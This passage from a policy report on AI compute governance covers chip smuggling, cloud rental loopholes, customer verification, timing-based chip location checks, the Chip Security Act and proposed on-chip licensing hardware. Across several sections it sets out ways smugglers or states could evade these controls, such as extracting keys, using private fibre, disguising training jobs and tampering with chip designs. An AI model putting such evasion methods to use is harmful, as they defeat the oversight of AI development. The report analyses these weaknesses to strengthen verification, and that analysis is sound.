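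The bureau also depends on other governments, since its agents cannot search a warehouse in Singapore on their own authority. Singapore does not consider itself bound to enforce another country's export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about where servers would end up. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export or transship American AI chips. More officers would help much more in countries that cooperate like this than in those that do not.

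### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that may not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could for years rent them in foreign data centres. They could upload their data, train a model and download it without any chip entering China. ByteDance's large Malaysian leases worked this way.

The law allowed this because of how it defines an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs "items" (goods, software and technology) when someone ships or transmits them out of the United States, moves them between foreign countries or transfers them to a new user within one. A Malaysian company that imports a chip and keeps it in its own building does not ship or transfer it again when a customer in Shanghai logs in. BIS similarly advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was a service, and that a service was not in itself an export.

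Some people argue that the law already covers chip rental. BIS can attach conditions to the original sale, so that a data centre gets its chips only if it promises not to serve certain customers. It can also restrict Americans from supporting some military and weapons activities, wherever the hardware is. In May 2025 it warned that exporters might need a licence to send chips to a cloud provider known to be training models for such purposes on behalf of Chinese customers. Outside export law, the president has emergency powers over transactions with foreigners, including services.

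Each route has gaps. Conditions on a sale do not cover chips that left the United States years ago without them. The military rules depend on someone knowing what the customer is doing, and they do not cover a commercial chatbot. Emergency powers require a declared emergency and can end with the next president. The November 2026 rule restricting Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad therefore went further than the bureau had gone before. If a cloud company sues, a court may have to decide whether the 2018 Act supports the rule.

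Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access as well as exports and transfers. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate. An earlier bill, the CLOUD AI Act of 2023, would have stopped Americans from giving Chinese companies remote use of restricted chips, but it did not pass. The three export-control bills that The Business Times lists in the defence text of December 2026 do not include the Remote Access Security Act, but Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks that package would make BIS license remote access anyway.

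Few House members voted against the bill, so its failure to become law sooner is hard to blame on the technology. Some of the hesitation is about whether banning rentals is wise. A rented chip stays where its owner can switch it off, and the provider can see how much the customer uses. Neither is possible with a smuggled chip. If a ban pushed Chinese developers towards smuggled chips or Huawei's, Washington would lose that control. But cutting off a customer doesn't stop it from using a model it has already trained and downloaded.

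### Knowing the customer

A licence requirement for renting chips works only if the cloud provider knows who the customer is. A barred buyer can open an account under another name or go through a subsidiary in a third country. In January 2024, BIS proposed a know-your-customer rule modelled on those that banks follow. The rule would have required American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the names, addresses, payment details and true owners behind foreign accounts. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

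The Biden administration left office a year later without making the rule final. The reporting duty for AI models rested on the executive order of 2023, which Trump revoked. The identity checks rested on an older order that Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, so his second administration still had a legal basis to finish that part. Checking a customer's passport and company records requires no new technology, and Ansari calls the mechanism technically straightforward for a single provider.

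Coordination between providers is harder. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 94 million H100-hours, a warning at a quarter of it would come at 23.5 million. A customer who divided the work equally among five providers would use just under 19 million at each and trigger no warning. Detecting this would require a government office or a clearing house to add up the totals, using the records of competing companies.

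### The objection from privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers have reason to dislike that idea. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the verifiers would be, how they would keep the information secure and whether showing it to the government would violate privacy or proprietary rights. Even a count of chip-hours is commercially sensitive, because a rival that saw it could tell when a company had started a large training run and roughly when to expect a new model. Cloud companies also fear that foreign customers will move to providers that do not report to the US government.

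American law only partly protects cloud customers' records. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers had no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank kept, and by that reasoning a cloud bill would not be private either. But in 2018 the court declined to extend that reasoning to mobile phone location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A federal statute also limits what many internet companies may give the government without legal process. Congress could add an exception to it for large clusters of AI chips, which few private individuals rent.

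Bernabei and colleagues suggest collecting only limited information, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and not the training data. Their other example, a snapshot of the model's weights, is a poor choice because the weights are the finished product, and a developer would rather hand over almost anything else. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist even modest collection, although they note that the largest American developers had said they were willing to work with the government on safety.

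The main reply to the privacy objection is that providers already hold most of the data a regulator would need. To bill customers and catch fraud, they record the type and number of chips, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now, and cites Sastry and colleagues' finding that existing data cover the core indicators. No one has to read a customer's files, so this answers the worry about spying on content. It answers the worry about trade secrets less well, because rivals would want to see the billing data. A provider could reduce that problem by reporting only customers above a high threshold.

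Billing records do not directly show what the chips were doing. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from external signs such as power consumption, network traffic, and processor and memory use. Ansari cites 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model when users were not trying to hide anything.

That is good enough to decide where to look, but not to justify accusing anyone. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are AI training, and the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds. It will flag about 47 of the training jobs and about 47 of the other 950, so half its alarms will be false. The classifier also cannot distinguish a lawful training run from a forbidden one, because that difference depends on the customer's identity.

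Nobody has systematically tested what happens when the customer tries to fool the classifier. A developer might add useless calculations, or pause and restart the work, to disguise its power use. These tricks would waste expensive chip time, and a provider might still notice a customer who rented thousands of linked chips for months to run what looked like weather forecasts. How much chip time a determined customer would have to waste is an open technical question that researchers could study now on ordinary cloud hardware.

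All of these methods also depend on the provider being honest. The 2024 proposal applied to American companies and their resellers, so it would not have covered a Singapore company renting out its own servers. Even if it had, the regulator would have relied on the provider to report on its own customers. If prosecutors are right about Megaspeed, the company was helping to divert chips to the customers it would have reported on.

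## Chip location checks and the Chip Security Act

Customer records are worthless if the cloud company keeping them is helping smugglers, and an official who visits once a year may be counting replicas. Location verification instead checks roughly where a chip is without relying on the owner's word, usually by timing how long the chip takes to respond to a message. The Chip Security Act, one of the three export-control measures in the defence bill for 2027, could make such checks compulsory for advanced American chips abroad. The chip industry told Congress that the checks might not be feasible, but one of the bill's sponsors says Nvidia told him in private that they were feasible.

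### Timing a reply

Each recent AI chip holds its own secret cryptographic key. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result. The server then checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance. As long as the key stays secret, no other machine can answer for the chip.

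Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Internet signals travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, so if the signal went through ordinary fibre all the way, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer than that, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay.

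Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest place in China where anyone could plausibly run a large cluster is the island of Hainan, almost 1,900 kilometres away. A chip that answers the server within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Hainan.

A smuggler can easily delay a reply, but adding 10 milliseconds raises the maximum distance from 1,500 to 3,000 kilometres, which only makes the chip look more suspicious. To make the chip look nearer, the smuggler would have to return the signature faster than light could carry it. A decoy computer in Kuala Lumpur would not help, because without the key it would have to forward the challenge to China and wait for the answer.

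The 1,000-kilometre limit is less secure because it assumes ordinary fibre. Radio links and some newer hollow fibres carry signals at close to the full speed of light, so a chip 1,400 kilometres away could answer in just under 10 milliseconds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that smugglers could use private fibre and fast connections to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This can defeat a test based on normal internet speeds but not one based on the speed of light, so a regulator who wants proof has to accept the larger circle that the speed of light gives.

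Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes software that estimates the chip's most likely location from a set of delays. A smuggler can shift this estimate by slowing the replies to some servers more than others, so it is useful for deciding where to look but, unlike the circles, cannot rule a place out. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That easily distinguishes Malaysia from China, but it would not show that someone had moved a server across town to a freight depot.

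### How to get round the check

A timed reply shows where the key is, and the key might not be in the chip. Someone who extracted it could load it into a cheap computer in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them, and they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests. The most important factor is how hard it is to steal keys in bulk. If each chip takes days in a laboratory, a smuggler with 8,000 of them would struggle to extract all the keys, but a software flaw that exposes every key would defeat the system. An opponent could also take over a landmark server and falsify the times.

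An easier way to evade the check is to leave the chip disconnected from the server that runs the check. A chip in a warehouse or a shipping container cannot respond, so officials have to treat a missing response as a warning. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers for China before anyone had switched them on in Southeast Asia. Thousands of chips would never have responded, which would have been obvious, but only to someone with a list of the chips and a date by which each should have come online.

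Some chips stop responding to location checks simply because they have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 chips a year, so a smuggler could pass off a few hundred missing chips as broken, but not 8,000. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a complementary check that works even on chips that cannot respond to a location challenge. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate.

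Too few servers would also weaken the system. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example in which signals take six times as long as they would through a direct fibre. A chip that really is in Johor, 300 kilometres from a server in Kuala Lumpur, would need 18 milliseconds to answer it. Because signals can't travel faster than light, that time proves only that the chip is within 2,700 kilometres of the server, a range that includes Hainan and Guangzhou. A server in Singapore, about 25 kilometres from the chip, would get the answer in 1.5 milliseconds and put the chip within 225 kilometres. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. The chip would have to answer a local server in less than a millisecond.

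Older chips are another gap in location checks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have stronger security features for proving their identity than the previous Hopper and Ampere generations, according to Webull's *Nvidia (NVDA.US) plans to introduce chip "location tracking" technology*. Engineers have built a rudimentary timing check for the H100, a Hopper chip, so the method is not limited to the newest hardware. But owners would have to install an update, and nobody can force a smuggler's customer in China to install it.

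Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check smugglers can evade is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, which is a reasonable standard for people who smuggle for profit. A smuggler who now needs a shell company and a freight firm would also need someone who can steal keys, or an explanation for every chip that doesn't respond to a check.

### From 180 days to a year

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes the bill as calling for "a location verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced chips".

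The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the bill on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes its main provision. The Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". Facility inspections, company attestations and timed signals would all qualify, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). The department needs to require only one of these, and it chooses which.

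These options would stop different kinds of smuggler. An attestation is a company's signed statement. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that people forged leases, and anyone willing to do that would presumably sign a false statement too. Surprise inspections work better, but the bill only asks for "periodic" ones, and Rehman objects that a company could use the warning to hide evidence. Timed signals would be hardest to evade. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly stalled earlier curbs on Nvidia, would choose among the options, so the bill could pass and have little effect.

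The committee also gave the department more time:

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requiring those stronger mechanisms | The secretary "shall" | The secretary "may", within two years of the assessment |

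If the bill became law in December 2026 with the later deadlines, basic checks could wait until December 2027 and stronger ones until December 2030. Rehman assumes that industry pressure explains the delay, but gives no direct evidence. The March version also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Officials would need that record to notice when a chip had stopped responding.

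Few politicians openly opposed the idea. The committee vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Dorsey (2026) also expressed support in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. The bill then had to wait for the defence bill, whose negotiated text the House Rules Committee was due to consider on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

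The Trump administration was also discussing software or physical changes to chips to track them better, a senior official said in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). When chips need an export licence, the Commerce Department can already make location checks a condition of it without waiting for Congress. Chips bound for Malaysia have generally needed a licence since November 2026.

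### "Of course we can do this"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Trade associations also argued in a letter that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law could take effect. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it.

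Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view (published 12 November 2026; summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). He said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that when the technical details came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

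Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But his account and the association's statement could both be true. Nvidia's engineers may have been confident they could build the feature even though nobody had yet tried it on a million chips held by people with a reason to cheat. "Untested" was a fair description in March, at least of large-scale use.

"Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia itself as saying software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, two sources said Google already tracked the AI chips in its data centres. Google's task is easier because it owns the buildings and its staff have no reason to fake a chip's location, but the example shows that tracking works across a very large fleet.

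### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had built much of what the bill asks for. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had demonstrated a feature that could use time delays to indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that Nvidia presented the software as a way for owners to look after their machines and had not formally confirmed that it could determine a chip's location.

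On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies must use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

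This is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection. It also suggests Nvidia could have acted sooner. The company made the software compulsory when its chief executive was about to face Congress and lawmakers were about to finish the defence bill, and it did not cite a technical breakthrough.

The requirement still leaves gaps. Nvidia gave no start date, and 100,000 chips are a small part of the millions it has sold. A buyer that never intends to open a data centre will not install the software, and may have bought its servers from a manufacturer such as Super Micro. Nvidia would then have to work through that manufacturer to cut the buyer off. The arrangement also relies on Nvidia to monitor customers it profits from selling to, although government audits would help address this conflict of interest.

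### Security, trust and cost

Nvidia's main public objection is that remote controls would weaken its chips' security. In 2025 it called backdoors and kill switches permanent flaws and a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. This is a strong argument against a switch that lets someone else turn a chip off, because a thief or a hostile government might learn to use it. It is much weaker against a location check that times a chip's reply, because the chip can sign a random number without revealing a customer's work or accepting an order to stop.

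Some risk remains, because the feature needs new code with access to both a secret key and the network, and a bug in that code could affect every chip that runs it. The CAIS Action Fund answers that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, so sending location adds little risk. This is persuasive for ordinary cloud companies, but a bank or an army that keeps its machines off the internet for security would have to open a connection it doesn't want. Inspections would suit it better.

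The objection about foreign trust had a test case less than three months after Cotton introduced the bill, when Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, including "tracking and positioning" functions. No American law required such functions, and Nvidia strongly denied that the H20 had any, as Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reports. The same article warns that other governments might respond to an American mandate by imposing their own tracking rules.

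The episode shows that even a proposal can give Beijing an argument against American chips, but it is weak evidence of lost sales, because Beijing had other reasons to steer its companies towards Huawei. Buyers in places like Malaysia and the Gulf matter more for the Act. If a check reveals only a chip's approximate location, Washington learns little that an honest buyer did not already state in the order. Some governments may still object to the principle, and Malaysia's interest in using Huawei for its own data suggests that a few would give something up to avoid American monitoring, though nobody has measured how many.

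The direct cost is small. Avellar and Grunewald put software development at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is only about 0.01 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government's work would need ten more employees and cost $12 million up to 2031, or about 1 per cent of the bureau's current budget each year. The estimate leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the mechanisms, which depends on the option the Commerce Department picks. Attestations would cost exporters least, so the industry has a reason to lobby for them after the bill passes.

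## Hardware that would measure and limit what chips do

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is running a chatbot or training a model that a treaty forbids. To find that out without trusting the owner, a regulator would need hardware that measures the chip's work, and to prevent forbidden work, it would need hardware that can block it. Engineers have proposed three main ways to build such hardware, and the case that compute governance faces a technical obstacle rests mostly on how unfinished these designs are.

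### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of tiny "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block does a small job that the chip can't work without, such as routing data, and stops when its licence runs out:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to a licensing authority.
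3. The authority signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the random number is new each time. An attacker who takes the chip apart finds no key that can sign new licences, because the public key can only check signatures. The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room.

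A compact signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks, each containing one, would take up at most 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Attackers usually need only one weakness, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. At over 5,000 blocks per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take more than 50 million separate alterations.

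This design limits how much a chip computes but proves little about what it computes, since the same licence would work for a weather forecast or a banned model. Petrie suggests that later versions could keep a signed log of the chip's work or accept only licences for approved tasks, but leaves both to future research.

### One guarded processor

The second design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a small "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could inspect everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure would surround both and erase their secret keys if anyone broke in. The processor's design would be public so rival states could check it for backdoors.

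Such a processor could sign a statement that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, without revealing anything else about the model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how thousands of chips could keep a joint count. Each processor keeps a list of all the chips whose work could have influenced its data, with the number of operations each has done. It attaches the list to any data it sends, and the receiving processor keeps the highest number it has seen for each chip.

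The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips exchanged only running totals, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With a list, A can identify 2,000 of B's 3,000 as its own, and reports 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a cluster already exchange.

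A developer could try to cheat by training a model up to the compute limit, exporting it and feeding it back in as if it were ordinary data. One defence is to delay large inputs. If the hardware stops every run at 10²⁶ FLOP and delays outside data by three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

FlexHEG could also help prove that a data centre had not done a forbidden run. The owner would produce signed records of every permitted job and all idle time, and the total would have to match the centre's full capacity. This would work only if every chip in the building had a guarantee processor, and the records wouldn't cover chips elsewhere. The processor also can't detect a user's intentions. For example, a search for software flaws involves the same calculations whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

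Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

### Counters that chips already have

The cheapest option is to use the performance counters in existing chips. An H100 counts its floating-point operations, memory accesses and network traffic. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) uses the clock speed and a single counter, which records how busy a chip's matrix circuits are, to estimate how much of their computing power the chips in a large working fleet are using. Ansari describes a RAND proposal to add a licence to such counters, so that a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the licence expired. Intel already uses a similar commercial model, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

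These counters would help a company measure its own chips, or a regulator check a company that cooperates. They are much less useful against an owner who cheats, because engineers built them for debugging and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes between checking a system one controls and checking a system someone else controls, where the verifier has to judge the other party's signals of compliance. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the second, harder problem by looking for signs of activity in how long calculations take and how the chip uses its memory. This method does not require trust in the manufacturer's counters, but it gives statistical evidence of use rather than an exact count.

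Secure enclaves could make the evidence more reliable. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an enclave as an isolated environment that protects data and code even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. A chip with an enclave can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The H100 has this feature, but Ansari reports that it did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands of chips. An owner could also run a forbidden job outside the enclave and not report it.

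Purely mathematical proofs would avoid the need to trust hardware, but the Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

### Ansari's ratings

Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and sorted its proposals into 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor chips, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each mechanism for readiness and gave two ratings to some because one version is further along than another.

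| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

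Ansari then judged how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a treaty with many members and voluntary action by companies. The main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. On-chip metering, FlexHEG, off-switches and proof of training all still require research. In proof of training, a developer saves records during a run so that an inspector can later repeat parts of it.

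Ansari's list of core treaty mechanisms also includes inspections and controls on chip factories, and Ansari rates power monitoring and chip registries highly for a treaty too. All four are ready now or need only engineering. A treaty could therefore count chips and inspect buildings with today's tools, but it could not yet measure or block individual computations in a way that a hostile owner couldn't defeat.

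The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work, made without a panel of engineers. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious view, and secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. The most important evidence, which does not depend on the ratings, is Ansari's finding that as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured either Petrie's security blocks or a FlexHEG chip, or tested one against physical attack.

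### Prototypes and timelines

FlexHEG's supporters had hoped for faster progress. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if someone funded a concerted effort. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, and the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions a successful demonstration. A power meter attached to a chip is useful, but it does not show that the enclosure or the joint count would survive an attack.

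Researchers have since worked on parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a whole cluster's traffic from outside the chips, but leaves open how to find chips the owner has not declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026) examines the limits of power measurement and notes that Nvidia's documentation does not state the accuracy of the A100's total energy counter.

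Ansari's timeline comes from a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues, who expected leading chip companies to need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms. They expected it to take another 4 years for enough chips to have them, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

Petrie and Aarne calculate it differently and get 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. If engineers could instead add the guarantee processor to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the network card, they think deployment could take two to four years. AI programming tools may speed up software development, but new chips would still take years to replace old ones.

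*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still estimated that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years, the same range as two and a half years earlier. The agenda may be repeating the old estimate, but a serious programme started in 2024 should have shortened the estimate by now.

### Three kinds of attacker

Whether a device is secure enough depends on who wants to break it. Ansari distinguishes between companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states.

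A company that wanted to avoid licence fees would mostly attack the software. It might modify badly protected firmware or disguise a training run as something else. Existing protections, such as chips that load only firmware signed by the manufacturer, can stop much of this. A company also has staff who might report it and assets that a court can seize.

A criminal group or a secret billion-dollar project could attack the hardware as well. It might measure tiny changes in power use to extract a secret key, or disturb the voltage as a chip checks a licence. Petrie's blocks hold no secret key in the main design, and an attacker would have to disturb thousands of them at once. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against such attacks, given how much space that protection takes up in bank cards. If each block had to be five times as large, 10,000 of them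 would occupy 2.5 per cent of an H100. That would still be practical, though a chip designer would rather use the space for computing.

States can alter individual circuits with laboratory equipment, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely slow. They are more dangerous before the chips are finished, when they could tamper with the design or bribe someone at the factory to put the same backdoor into every chip. Having 10,000 blocks would not help if they all shared the flaw. Stealing the authority's signing key would be just as effective. Petrie's proposed defenses include mixing several block designs, splitting the key among several parties, and taking apart a random sample of finished chips.

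Existing standards offer limited reassurance. *AI Security Priorities* notes that FIPS 140-3, the American standard for tamper-resistant security devices, was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind. In April 2025 only four devices on sale had the highest FIPS 140 rating, according to Petrie and Aarne. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose than these devices because they give off far more heat, and technicians need access to the machines for repairs.

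### When a broken seal is enough

Ansari argues that perfect protection is the wrong standard for hardware used in an AI treaty. The hardware could instead be designed to be tamper-evident, so that inspectors would find out about an attack even if it succeeded. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material, but it tries to make sure that diversion leaves evidence.

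Suppose a state has a million declared chips and has secretly tampered with 10,000 of them. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. The examination must then reveal the tampering. People have defeated some Cold War seals, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with cameras and other sensors. The state must also be unable to hide altered chips by reporting them lost.

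Petrie and Aarne say that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done. It is not enough for promises about what a chip will do in future, because a state that has decided to leave a treaty openly does not care whether its tampering is detected. For those promises, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could get past the guarantee processor.

A treaty that relies on verification alone could therefore use much simpler hardware than one that relies on chips that prevent violations. Petrie and Aarne think a small team could adapt existing seals and cameras to data centres within one to three years. But evidence helps only if it arrives while the other parties can still respond, and an annual inspection would be too late if a state could train a dangerous model in three months.

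### How much anyone has spent

Much of this technology is missing partly because few people have paid for it. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 from two philanthropic funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The semiconductor industry spent more than twice that amount on its campaign to keep selling technology to China. The $4 million excludes funding from ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned the FlexHEG reports, and any research inside chip companies.

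Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the four main projects total about 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the effort to combine them. Even $100 million would be less than 0.1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, and a government that took the danger seriously would not find it expensive.

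More funding earlier would probably have produced prototypes by now, and testing them would have shown which parts fail. It might still not have produced an enclosure that can withstand an attack by a state, because nobody knows whether one can be built for an AI chip, which runs hot and needs frequent repairs. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security.

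### Who would have to order it

Research money alone would not put the hardware into the world's data centres. Petrie's security blocks have to be part of the chip's design, so Nvidia or another designer must agree to include them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI data centres, tells buyers to ask for such features during chip design, because nobody can add them after the design goes to the factory.

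AI companies already have a reason to ask for enclosures and attestation, which would help stop thieves from copying their models. But no customer benefits from a licence that lets someone else turn off its chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that manufacturers would probably need a legal or treaty mandate to include one.

The United States could require such hardware without a treaty, because it controls exports of the chips that most of the world wants. Petrie and colleagues suggest making security hardware a condition of export licences or government purchases, though they note that no standard exists for tamper protection on AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department assess mechanisms stronger than location checks, but would let it decide whether to require them.

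The US government would object to a foreign off-switch in its own machines. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 aims to ensure that no company or foreign adversary can disable systems that American forces depend on, according to *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, a paper from Eclypsium, which sells hardware security. Other countries' militaries presumably have the same objection to chips that the United States could disable.

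Politics explains much of the delay, because governments could have paid for the research and ordered the features years ago. But a government that decided to order them today would still have no tested device.

### Sharing the keys among governments

The researcher David Dalrymple's original FlexHEG idea was that chips would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves and report to nobody. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now doubt that early versions could do this. Ansari attributes the doubt partly to sovereignty, but the reasons in the FlexHEG report are technical: a chip cannot observe malicious intent, nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to test, and the software and the enclosure would have to be almost perfect. The report treats sovereignty as a separate objection to binding international rules, one that would remain even if the automatic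 checks worked.

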